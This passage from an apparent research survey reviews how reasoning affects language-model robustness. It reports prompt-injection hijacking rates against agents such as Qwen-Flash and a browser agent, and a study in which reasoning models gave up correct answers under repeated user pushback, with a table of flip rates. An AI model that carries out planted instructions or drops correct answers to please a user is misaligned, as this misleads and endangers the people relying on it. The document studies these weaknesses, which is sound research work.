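Some of the disagreement comes from how much each attack benefits from a more competent model. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen-Flash, an Alibaba model, more vulnerable to planted instructions in nearly every setting, because the model got better at carrying them out but no better at detecting them. In a simulated bank, reasoning raised the success rate of ordinary injections from 33.3% to 66.0%. Wu and colleagues' models only had to ignore an instruction, so extra competence helped the attacker little. Reasoning has less room to help or harm an agent that is already well protected. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, injections against Claude Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning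 and never without it.

Training may matter as well. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that computation at answering time helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data. Its experiments support this, since models that were already more robust gained more from reasoning, and model size did not explain the difference. On this account, reasoning helps a model apply its safety training but does little if that training covered nothing relevant. That fits the contrast between o1 and the small Qwen3 models. It fits Kimi K2 and Grok less well, since both were very easy to attack without reasoning but improved enormously with it. Perhaps their reasoning versions had also received better safety training.

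### Holding on to a correct answer

Another kind of manipulation is talking a model out of a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, they sent eight objections in random order, such as mild doubt, rudeness or a claim that most people disagreed. The last column of the table shows the share of initially correct answers that the model changed at least once.

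| Model | Correct at first | Changed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 5.7% |
| Grok 3 | 85.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 92.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 89.9% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 52.3% |

Most of these changes were temporary. In every model, the most common pattern was to give wrong answers for at least two rounds and then return to the right one. Eight of the nine models, all but Claude, were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Their advantage was small. GPT-4o is also older and weaker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

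Among the nine reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to abandon correct answers more often when challenged. The rank correlation is about 0.73, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers challenged only correct answers, so the more accurate models probably had to defend answers to more of the hard questions. The models also come from only six developers, so they are not independent cases.

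How well each type of objection worked depended on the model. The researchers report that suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective type in every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective in most. Appeals to majority opinion worked especially well on Claude, and emotional appeals and rudeness worked especially well on the GPT models. The advantage of suggesting a specific wrong answer seems smaller when measured by the number of failures. It accounted for 155 of the 1,108 failures tied to a type of objection, compared with an average of about 139 per type, and 44 of the 155 came from Grok 4.1 alone.

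Giving way on a fact and giving way to a harmful request are different weaknesses. A model can check a fact by working through the question again, and it should change its mind if the user has a good argument. With a harmful request, the user may say nothing false, and the model should refuse even if every argument sounds reasonable. A model can also have one weakness without the other. Claude 4.5 changed its answers more than any other model here, yet all three Claude 4.5 models were among the hardest to break in Conley and Chang's multi-turn attacks.
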